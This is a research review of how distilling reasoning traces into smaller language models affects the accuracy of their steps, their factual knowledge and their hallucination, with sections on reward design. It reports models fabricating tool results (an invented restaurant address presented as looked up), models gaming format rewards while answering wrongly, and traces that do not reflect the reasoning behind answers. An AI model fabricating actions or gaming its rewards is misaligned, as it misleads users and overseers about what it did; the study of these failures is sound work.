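A simpler explanation would be that the distilled student picks an answer first and then makes up reasons for it, but a test by Jiang and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this. They asked the model for its answer before it had written any reasoning, and again after each step. The distilled student was less committed in advance. Before the first step, it gave an average probability of 0.64 to the option it would finally choose, compared with 0.75 for the untrained student. It also settled on its answer slightly later.

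Readers also cannot tell from the student's hedging that its steps have become less accurate. The student used words such as "may" and "likely" about as often after distillation as before, even though the steps without them had become less accurate too. Within a trace, a step with such a word was still about 24 points more likely to contain an error than a step without one.

### Keeping only the right answers

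*Closing the Data Loop* (2026) describes a typical filter for correct answers. A teacher model generated five worked solutions for each problem, and a verifier model kept those whose answers agreed with the reference, which left 459,600 solutions.

In medicine, keeping only the distilled student's traces with right answers would have lowered its step error rate only from 50.3% to 40.5%. On the 784 questions that the student got right both before and after distillation, the rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. The student's training traces had also been filtered for right answers, and the teacher's steps had fairly few errors, so filtering the training data did not prevent the rise in step errors either.

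A filter can also miss traces that contain no false steps. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B solve 935 math problems in two ways. In one, the model was given only the problem. In the other, it was also given the answer and had to write reasoning that led to it, a common remedy when a model cannot solve a problem by itself. The researchers kept only correct solutions and trained a copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on unaided solutions scored 95.1% on MATH-500, about the same as before training, while the other scored 78.9%. On AIME problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%.

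Kim and colleagues had seen a similar loss after training on answers written with the solution in view, and in their case a lack of exploration seemed to be the cause. When Lee and colleagues cut the unaided traces to the length of the others, the student still scored 95.0%, so shortness alone does no harm. When the model saw the answer but was told to derive the result first, the student scored 90.7%. Most of the loss came from the instruction to justify a known answer. The worst traces stated the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning.

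Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, so a developer who used only those tests would not have noticed the damage. Showing a model the answer does not reliably improve what it writes. Ling and colleagues tested four models and found that traces written with the answer in view were rated slightly better on one set of questions but showed no consistent improvement on the other three sets.

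### Other students and subjects

The medical result holds for several student models but not all. Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with four more models and with tests in other subjects.

| Student and test | Accuracy | Step error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA (500 questions) | 71.6 → 76.6 | 31.0 → 50.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6 → 80.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
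| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA (medical exams) | 59.6 → 59.4 | 32.2 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedBullets5 (clinical cases) | 53.4 → 57.4 | 65.5 → 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 92.4 → 92.6 | 6.7 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6 → 94.6 | 9.2 → 8.6 |

The larger Qwen students lost much less accuracy in their steps than the 8B one, though the 32B student lost slightly more than the 14B one. These results do not show whether the loss would disappear in a much larger model.

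Mistral-7B is the only student whose answers and steps both seemed to improve. The researchers' explanation is that it started out so weak that the traces taught it some of the medicine it lacked. That is plausible, but the judge left 14.9% of its steps undecided after distillation, compared with 0.1% before. If all the undecided steps were errors, the step error rate would be 56.5% before and 56.7% after, so the steps would not have improved.

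On GSM8K, the step error rate rose although accuracy hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues do not count this as a replication, because the teacher's steps had a higher error rate than the untrained student's (8.8%, against 6.7%), and a student may get worse by copying a worse source. The teacher's steps were also less accurate on a subset of MATH. Still, the distilled student's error rate on GSM8K was higher than both the teacher's and the untrained student's, so the result is weak evidence that the problem extends beyond medicine. On ARC-Challenge, the step error rate showed no clear change, falling by 0.6 points when the researchers pooled all steps and rising by 1.1 points when they averaged by question.

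### How much an answer reveals about the steps

In the opening counting problem, each number is used to calculate the next, so if the overlap is wrong, the total is almost sure to be wrong. The false claim about gout crystals doesn't affect the answer, because the location of the pain is enough to pick the right option. A medical trace may also contain a false statement about a disease that the model later rules out, which doesn't affect the answer either.

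Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, express this with two probabilities. Let α be the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is sound, and β the chance of a right answer when it is not. If a share p of all traces is sound, the share of sound traces among those with right answers is

pα / (pα + (1 − p)β).

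Suppose half of all traces are sound (p = 0.5) and 95% of sound traces reach the right answer (α = 0.95). When the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as on the AIME, flawed reasoning will seldom reach it, so β, the share of unsound traces that do, might be 0.05. Then 95% of the traces that pass the filter are sound, and the filter is nearly sufficient. In a four-option medical question, a guess is right a quarter of the time and many false steps don't change the answer, so β might be 0.6. Then only 61% of the traces that pass are sound, so the filter helps only slightly.

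The gap between α and β also determines how well reinforcement learning on final answers can teach sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues prove that methods like GRPO, on average, make sound traces more likely whenever α is greater than β. With the numbers above, the push towards sound traces is less than half as strong in the medical case as in the mathematical one. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reaches a compatible result in a simplified model of training, where rewarding the answer strengthens a step only to the extent that the step makes success more likely.

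In mathematics, there is evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning as well as its answers. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved only if a judge model also approved the reasoning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model stayed ahead by this measure even when both models had 1,024 attempts, whereas the original model caught up when only answers counted. The trained model's advantage was less clear on easier tests and absent on Minerva, a set with many physics problems. During training, many solutions to easy problems still contained flawed reasoning even after nearly all the answers were correct.

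However, how tightly the answer depends on the steps cannot be the only thing that matters. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored the reasoning of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The reasoning was flawed in 68% of their correct answers on HotpotQA, 55% on GSM8K and 51% on ARC. The figure for HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, fits the argument, but GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, should have had the lowest share. Reasoning counted as flawed if it scored below 0.8, so these shares are not directly comparable with step error rates.

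### Audits that point the other way

No other group seems to have repeated the audit by Jiang and colleagues, but some studies of medical training have reported better reasoning. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) checked each step against medical textbooks and found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on medical traces raised the share of factually correct steps from 49.7% to 63.4%. This model had only been pretrained and started with about half its steps wrong, so it may resemble Mistral-7B more than Qwen3-8B. Its steps became more accurate but less useful, as the amount each step raised the probability of the right answer fell from 0.39 to 0.22.

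In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), a judge model compared 50 pairs of predictions from before and after training that rewarded correct forecasts. It rated the trained model's clinical reasoning as better in 78% of pairs and its medical knowledge as better in 92%. However, the judge model was given whole answers, and the trained model's were generally more detailed, which may have affected the ratings.

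*MedGuideX* (2026) provides better evidence because physicians compared the models' reasoning. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on material derived from clinical guidelines, then chose 30 cases that both this model and GPT-5.0 had diagnosed correctly. The physicians, who did not know which model was which, rated the smaller model's reasoning higher on clinical substance and about equal on clarity. The study compares two different models rather than one model before and after training, so it does not contradict the decline in Qwen3-8B. It suggests that training text built from explicit clinical rules can improve a rationale in ways that do not show in the final diagnosis.

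Good reasoning in the training text does not guarantee better answers, either. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), a clinical expert rated model-written rationales about dementia risk highly for medical accuracy and faithfulness to the patient's record. But training a model to write such rationales before predicting made its predictions worse.

### Traces that do not explain the answer

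Every audit of this kind faces the objection that the answer may not depend on the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a trace faithfully explains an answer only if it identifies every factor that mattered and correctly describes how those factors combined. If a trace doesn't meet that standard, false steps in it are poor evidence that the model's actual reasoning has become worse.

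Several experiments support the premise that a model can answer correctly without reasoning correctly. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models on questions paired with right answers and deliberately wrong traces, the written reasoning steps that precede an answer. One question asked where a man had worked during his time at a university. A trained model named the wrong relation between the dates and cited an irrelevant job at an air force college, but still gave the right employer, a museum. Training on wrong traces did not consistently lower accuracy, and correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems.

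Ordinary reinforcement learning can also weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with rewards for right answers. They cut its reasoning traces short at successive points to see whether the answer changed. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the trace affected the answer less as training went on. On 17, another model became less able to work out the answer from the trace without the question. Where both measures ended up very low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. A small amount of fine-tuning on good traces before reinforcement learning raised both measures.

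Jiang and colleagues accept the point and limit their claim to the text. People read medical traces as justifications, developers monitor them for unsafe behavior, and later models train on them, so a false statement can do harm whether or not it influenced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a trace can reflect exactly what a model relied on and still be wrong. The audit therefore shows that the student's written reasoning became less accurate, but it is much weaker evidence that the student became worse at thinking about medicine.

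Readers are unlikely to catch the false steps. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning was flawed, and they often overlooked missing steps. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that misleading model responses often failed to improve physicians' diagnoses or made them worse, and that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect. The study's estimates are very imprecise.

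The danger to later models is less certain. In mathematics, student models learned nearly as much from ordinary wrong solutions as from right ones, because most of the steps were sound and the errors varied. Medical errors may be harder to average out, since a student model cannot deduce which crystals cause gout. But Jiang and colleagues did not train another model on the distilled student's traces, so nobody has yet measured how many of its false claims a later model would repeat.

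## Whether distilled reasoning costs factual knowledge

Reasoning models train mainly on mathematics, logic and code, which give them little practice in recalling names and dates. The 2023 imitation models did worse on short factual questions after training on ChatGPT's answers. Since 2025, several studies have tested for the same effect in student models trained on reasoning traces.

### Short questions before and after distillation

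Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared released reasoning models with the models they were trained from, or with the nearest available version. They asked the models 4,326 questions from SimpleQA and 17,944 from TriviaQA, without giving them documents to consult. The table shows accuracy for the five models trained only by distillation.

| Starting model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA | Average |
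| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 | 35.2 → 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 | 34.7 → 31.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 | 48.0 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 | 36.9 → 35.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 | 34.2 → 33.8 |

All five averages fell, four of them by less than 3 points. With this many questions, chance would rarely move a score by more than one or two points, so most of the larger changes are real, but they differ in direction. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-14B improved on TriviaQA and got worse on SimpleQA, which is much harder because its makers chose questions that GPT-4 had trouble answering. Qwen3-14B gave a third fewer correct answers on SimpleQA. Qwen2.5-14B shows the opposite pattern across the two tests, so the results don't consistently support the idea that distillation mainly endangers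 obscure facts.

Four models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning improved on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. The other three gained a point or less on SimpleQA and 2.4 to 4.0 points on TriviaQA. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning mostly lowered scores, and one 7B model fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues conclude that using both stages reduces hallucination, while using either alone tends to increase it.

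The comparison doesn't establish that distilled reasoning reduces factual knowledge. None of the four fully trained models shares a starting model with any of the distilled students, so the difference could come from the model families. The researchers also tested Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on and off. It scored 4 points higher on TriviaQA with thinking on, which shows that reasoning before answering helps a model recall facts but doesn't show how training affected its knowledge. Qwen3-32B also graded all the answers. The researchers acknowledge that they analyzed released models rather than training their own under controlled conditions.

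### Loops, mismatches and calibration

To explain the drops, Yao and colleagues looked for two faults in the wrong answers. One is flaw repetition, in which a model keeps returning to the same bad idea in slightly different words. Asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, one model repeated a false quotation until it ran out of space, and never answered. The other fault is a mismatch between trace and answer. A distilled student concluded in its trace that Freddie Keppard had founded the Red Hot Peppers, then named Fred Hager. (The study lists Keppard as the right answer, although the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

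Repetition appeared in 9.7% of a distilled 7B student's wrong answers on SimpleQA and 17.9% on TriviaQA, compared with under 6% on both for a fully trained model. Mismatches were rare in both models, at 1.0% to 1.7%. Suppose the Llama-3.1-8B student repeated itself as often as the 7B one. It got 52.8% of TriviaQA questions wrong, so repetition would affect

0.179 × 52.8% ≈ 9.5%

of all questions, while its accuracy fell by 16 points. Loops could then explain a little over half of the largest drop in the table, at most. A model that never finishes may also have the fact stored.

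The researchers measured calibration on TriviaQA, using agreement among ten answers to each question as the model's confidence. Expected calibration error rose from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.112 to 0.127 for the Qwen2.5-14B student. They associate this rise with hallucination, but Qwen3-14B, which had the larger rise, also became more accurate on the same test. In medicine, Jiang and colleagues found that calibration improved while reasoning steps became less accurate. Calibration is therefore poor evidence of whether a student gained or lost knowledge.

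Yao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right, and report that it was less accurate on distilled models. Nearly all the classifier's accuracies are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores, so they add no independent evidence. A similar classifier by Jiang and colleagues separated false steps from sound ones about equally well before and after distillation, so the distilled model's internal activity still contained signs that a step was false even when the model wrote it.

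Large changes to the weights do not explain the losses either. DeepMath-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, lost 20 points on TriviaQA even though its average weight moved about a fortieth as far as Qwen3-14B's. The model whose weights moved furthest improved. These results are more consistent with a change in how models answer than with the wholesale erasure of facts.

### Larger drops on hallucination tests

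*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, 2025) reports much larger losses. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, HalluQA is a Chinese counterpart, and HaluEval-QA requires choosing the correct answer from two candidates. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers.

| Comparison | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat model → distilled from R1 | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
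| Llama-3.1-8B, chat model → distilled from R1 | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |

A model that tossed a coin would get 50% on HaluEval-QA, so 11.6% cannot be a simple measure of ignorance. Suppose that the 7B student guessed whenever it gave a usable answer, and that all its other responses counted as wrong. If f is the share of unusable responses, then

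0.5 × (1 − f) = 0.116

and f is 77%. The student may instead have preferred the false candidates, but either way the score reflects something besides missing facts. Li and Ng's own training method, which included only 2,000 factual questions, raised the Qwen2.5-7B base model from 48.0% to 83.0% on this test, far more than so few questions could have taught it. The starting points differ too, since DeepSeek built its 7B student from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 and not from the chat model in the table.

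Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval-QA cases that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of R1's errors came from wrong steps in the reasoning. The next most common fault was sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer, and in some cases R1 reached the right answer while reasoning but then moved on to a wrong one. The sample leaves out the questions on which R1 corrected V3, and it contains no distilled students. Li and Ng's main finding also has to be reconciled with R1's gains on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. A long trace may help a model find a fact when nothing suggests a wrong answer, but may also give it more chances to accept a false answer it has been shown.

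*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models invent software tools, which doesn't depend on their factual knowledge. Each request can be met only with a particular tool, such as a restaurant directory, but the model is given no tool or an irrelevant one. The only good response is to say that the tool is missing. Asked for the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant, Qwen2.5-7B's chat version claimed to have used the directory and gave "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

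With no tool available, the Qwen chat model made something up in 34.8% of cases, and the student distilled from R1 did so in 74.3%. For Llama-3.1-8B, distillation raised the rate from 62.5% to 96.3%. With an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 54.7% to 78.7% for Qwen, while Llama was already at 99.7% before distillation. DeepSeek-R1, the teacher of both students, was also the judge.

*The Reasoning Trap* includes a more controlled experiment with reinforcement learning on tool use. Training without written reasoning raised Qwen's rate from 34.8% to 41.4%, while training that required reasoning first raised it to 90.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to the reasoning. The model that reasoned also learned the task much better, with a reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so the cause may instead be a stronger habit of using tools. But the rate also rose during training on school arithmetic,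 which involves no tools.

### How a student could learn to guess

The main proposed explanation is that a more knowledgeable teacher's answers can teach a student to guess, which is the explanation Gudibande and colleagues gave for imitation models. Leo Gao had already argued in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) that imitating an expert makes a model miscalibrated. In 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg raised the same concern about fine-tuning language models.

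Suppose a teacher model has learned the answers to 90 of 100 questions and responds "I don't know" to the other 10, while its student has learned only 50 of the answers. If the student also learns to decline only 10 questions, it will guess on 40, and those guesses will probably be wrong but written in the same tone as its other 50 answers.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the first careful test. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S 170 times, using ten prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and as highly known if its most probable answer was right with every prompt. Then they fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size, all with true answers but with different shares of unknown facts.

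The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, it had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned them all and got worse at other questions. Over the whole set of runs, test accuracy roughly followed

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

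where k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model had learned so far, as shares of the training set. The harm extended to other kinds of question, though less strongly, with a coefficient of −3.0 in place of −8.3. Learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

The researchers also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training set consisted of such questions, the model answered 58.7% of test questions, 61.8% of them correctly. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model trained to answer everything. This is good evidence that the training text teaches a model when to answer as well as what to say.

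Later work is consistent with this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the unfamiliar examples they trained on. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment closer to distillation, in which a student model became less factual when it trained on text written with the help of retrieved documents than when it trained on text a pretrained model had written unaided. The retrieved documents presumably added facts that the student did not know.

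### Interference between similar facts

A habit of guessing does not fully explain Gekhman and colleagues' results. After 50 training passes over unknown facts alone, accuracy on *highly known* questions was 55.8%, down from 95.6% at the best stopping point. Guessing should add wrong answers where a model knows nothing, but the model had reliably known these facts.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, then looked for its cause. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when the training set contained only known facts.

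One experiment used invented places, each assigned to a real country, to separate guessing from interference. Some had names like "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds teach the model to state facts it has no basis for, so if the harm comes from a general habit of guessing, they should do similar amounts of it. With 10,000 invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points for the names and 2.1 for the codes. With a million, it fell by 39 points for the names and at most 4 for the codes. Names with one or two pieces replaced by bits of code reduced accuracy by an intermediate amount.

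The researchers model this as a memory in which each subject has a direction and similar subjects have similar directions. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece then changes the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan by

Δs = η · g · ρ

where η is the learning rate, g depends on the answers involved and ρ measures how far the two directions overlap. Bergadena resembles real cities closely enough to pull Milan towards Greece, and a random code does not. This also explains why storage space isn't the problem, since a million codes took up as many facts as a million names.

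The experiment is strong evidence for interference but weaker evidence against guessing. A model can easily tell a random code from a city's name, so it could have learned to guess only about codes. More importantly, all the test questions were about facts the model had known, and guessing matters most for facts it had not known. Both mechanisms may operate, but on different questions.

In a more realistic test, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the machine-written dataset from 2023. A judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to reference answers 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8% before, but the Qwen model's accuracy on facts outside the training set fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. The preference and accuracy results come from different points in training, and the factual loss is small. The researchers avoided it by also penalizing the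 model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. With this penalty, factual accuracy rose to 85.2% and the preference score to 52.3%.

### Lost, not retrieved, or guessed

A student model can give more wrong answers because it has lost facts, because it no longer retrieves them, or because it guesses where it used to decline to answer. The shift to guessing may not show in an accuracy score.

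| Outcome | Effect on accuracy | How to recognize it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge lost | Falls | The answer stays wrong with new wording, repeated tries, more reasoning and retraining on unrelated questions |
| Knowledge not retrieved | Falls | One of these brings the answer back |
| Guessing in place of declining | Stays level or rises slightly | Wrong answers increase and refusals decrease |

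The evidence for guessing is the most direct. The tool tests measure it without relying on what a model knows, and replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" sharply reduced wrong answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to decline, even when a question has no answer.

There is also good evidence that models often fail to retrieve what they know. It includes the loops, the gain from Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, and the recovery of Cho's model after training on false answers. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 also often failed to recall facts they had stored.

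Permanent loss is harder to show. The 39-point drop after training on a million invented places may be an example, but Kaplan and colleagues did not try to recover the facts, and they note that some of the errors may reflect damaged recall. For the distilled students in the first table, nobody seems to have published the necessary breakdown. Some of these students answer fewer factual questions correctly, but Yao and colleagues report neither refusals nor attempts at recovery, so it is unclear whether the students know less.

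### Newer models

The 2026 revision of *The Reasoning Trap* compares several newer chat models with their reasoning versions. With no tool available, the rate of invented results rose from 3.4% to 29.4% for a 4B Qwen3 model from July 2025, from 3.7% to 6.1% for the 235B Qwen3 model, and from 1.0% to 4.4% for Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters. The rates also rose in the older models, but those for the large newer models are far lower. These comparisons cover reasoning versions in general, so distillation may not be the cause of the increase.

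It is still unclear whether distilled reasoning reduces factual knowledge. The January survey describes a continuing debate over whether reasoning models that have gone through every training stage hallucinate more. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (July 2026) still treats long traces as a risk because they can add unsupported claims and amplify early mistakes. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that reasoning models can hallucinate more than standard ones in long answers.

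Scores for the latest models cannot show whether training on distilled reasoning reduces factual knowledge, because they come without a matching score from before that training. Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience show that leading models differ greatly in how readily they guess, but not how much of that difference comes from synthetic or distilled text. No published study seems to have repeated Yao and colleagues' before-and-after comparison on distilled models from 2026.

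Moving to on-policy distillation may make the problem worse for factual subjects. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 answers to each question and checked which ones a teacher's probabilities would reinforce. With a 32B teacher, the training loss favored a wrong answer over a right one on 35% to 38% of mathematics questions, compared with 50% on MMLU-Pro and 66% on SuperGPQA, both broad tests of academic knowledge. The SuperGPQA figure was slightly lower with an 8B teacher, at 60%, so using a larger teacher did not help there.

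## Whether style and content need separate training signals

A student model trained to match a teacher's probabilities becomes more like the teacher, including where the teacher is wrong. Training on general ratings instead favors whatever the raters like, including polished prose. Many researchers have therefore tried to use a separate training signal for truth.

1. A single loss or score covers both the form of a text and its truth.
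2. Form is easier to improve than truth.
3. So training can improve the score through form alone.
4. So truth needs a separate signal, which better form cannot satisfy.

The 2023 imitation models fit this argument well, since they came close to ChatGPT's style while their scores on factual questions fell. But a student model can stop improving in form, for example once it uses lists as often as its teacher. The argument is therefore stronger for short training runs and for aspects of form that have no natural limit, such as length.

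### Adding scores or setting conditions

Suppose answer A gets 0.9 for style and 0.4 for correctness, while answer B gets 0.6 and 0.8. A score that gives style 70% of the weight ranks A higher:

A: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

B: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66

A rule that compares correctness first, and uses style only to break ties, picks B.

B would also win if style had less than 57% of the weight. But besides choosing between finished answers, training strengthens whatever raises the score fastest. Suppose a round of training can raise either style by 0.3 or correctness by 0.05. Even if style has only 20% of the weight, the gain in style adds 0.06 to the score, while the gain in correctness adds 0.04. The developer would have to cut the weight of style below about 14% for the gain in correctness to add more.

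Some developers add style and content terms together in a single reward. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), which covers training in Indian languages, one reward is the share of the prompt's instructions that the answer follows, plus 0.3 times the share of words in the requested script, minus 0.3 for repetition. The paper notes that an answer in the right script can still be wrong.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a model that was rewarded for its format while getting the problems wrong. It recommends multiplying the format and correctness scores instead of adding them, so that good format earns almost nothing unless the answer is right. *R3S* (2026), on multilingual reasoning, uses a similar reward. A right answer gets 1 if it has the required format and language and doesn't repeat itself, a wrong answer that meets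 the same conditions gets 0.1, and everything else gets 0.

The 0.1 reward for format can affect training more than its size suggests. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, subtracts the average reward of all the attempts at a question and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem, all of them wrong, and four are well formed. The rewards are 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the well-formed attempts get +1 and the others get −1. Four right answers with a reward of 1 and four wrong ones with a reward of 0 would produce the same values. On problems that a model cannot solve yet, GRPO therefore reinforces format as strongly as it would reinforce correctness, however small the format reward is. This may do little harm, because the signal disappears once every attempt is well formed, and a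 program needs the format to locate the answer it grades.

Checking content may take more than one reward. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses six extra rewards. Two check the structure of the output, two check the citation format and the legal style, and two check whether the cited statute exists and whether the conclusion is consistent with it. A well-formed answer that cites an invented statute would pass the first four checks. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) defines one reward for choosing the right letter on four-option science questions and another for the format. The reward for the letter doesn't depend on form, but a random guess earns it a quarter of the time.

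### More weight on content tokens

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can keep a single loss but give some tokens more weight:

L = Σ wₜ · (−log pₜ) / Σ wₜ

In the 60-token answer used earlier to explain imitation, the three tokens that carried the content (the name, the year and the place) accounted for 5% of the loss at the start. Giving each of them a weight of 10 and every other token a weight of 1 raises their share to 34%. Once the student has learned the style, the same weights raise their share from 38% to 86%, so training concentrates on them.

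The developer first has to find these tokens, for example with the shuffling test that separated boilerplate from reasoning tokens in examples of tool use.

Extra weight on content tokens separates content from style, but not true content from false. If the training text gives the overlap in the counting problem as the multiples of 24, then "24" is a content token, and the extra weight reinforces the error. Even true content can cause problems. Gekhman and colleagues' model got worse at other questions as it learned facts it had not known before, and extra weight on names and dates would speed up that learning. The method therefore suits checked text on subjects the student already knows fairly well. Dynamic fine-tuning, which Qian and colleagues used, does nearly the opposite, giving the least weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability.

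### Preference training with a factuality score

FLAME, a 2024 method, scores factuality separately. It sorts instructions by whether they ask for facts. For factual instructions, the model trains on its own answers, so that it doesn't learn to state facts it hasn't learned. For the others, it trains on human-written answers. In the next stage, direct preference optimization, FLAME forms pairs by ranking answers. It ranks answers to factual instructions by the share of their claims that the evidence supports, and other answers by how well they follow the instruction.

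Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt FLAME and four later methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and its judge. Their 70-billion-parameter version of FLAME scored 54.2 for factual precision on biographies, compared with 47.9 in the original paper. But its answers won only 37.7% of comparisons with those of a model that had ordinary preference training, down from 51.2% in the original paper. In the rebuilt version, the separate score for facts made general answers less helpful, contrary to the original paper's claim.

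The four later methods use other signals.

- **FactAlign** labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable.
- **KnowRL** gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, plus points for format and for factual reasoning.
- **FactGRPO**, the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, rewards supported claims in long answers.
- **FAITH** estimates from repeated samples whether the model knows the answer, and writes this estimate into the prompt.

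Amatya and colleagues compared all five by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one. The table shows results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The counts of wrong answers were calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Declined | TruthfulQA accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34 | 154 | 812 | 41.6% |
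| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 17.0% |

Amatya and colleagues conclude that no method substantially improved factuality. That is fair for accuracy but slightly harsh on FLAME, which avoided 37 wrong answers while losing two right ones. FactGRPO and FAITH, which are meant to make a model more factual, did real damage by turning a model that usually declined to answer into one that usually guessed.

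The design of each reward explains some of these results. FAITH trains on short reference answers, and its reward model accepts any response that the reference answer contains, so the model learned to reply in a word or two. Asked for a biography, it gave 0.6 claims on average. With KnowRL's points, a model that has a chance p of being right can expect

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

from answering and 1 from declining, so it should answer only if p is above two thirds. On questions as hard as SimpleQA's, that means declining nearly everything. Some of the KnowRL training runs did collapse into refusals, though the one in the table did not.

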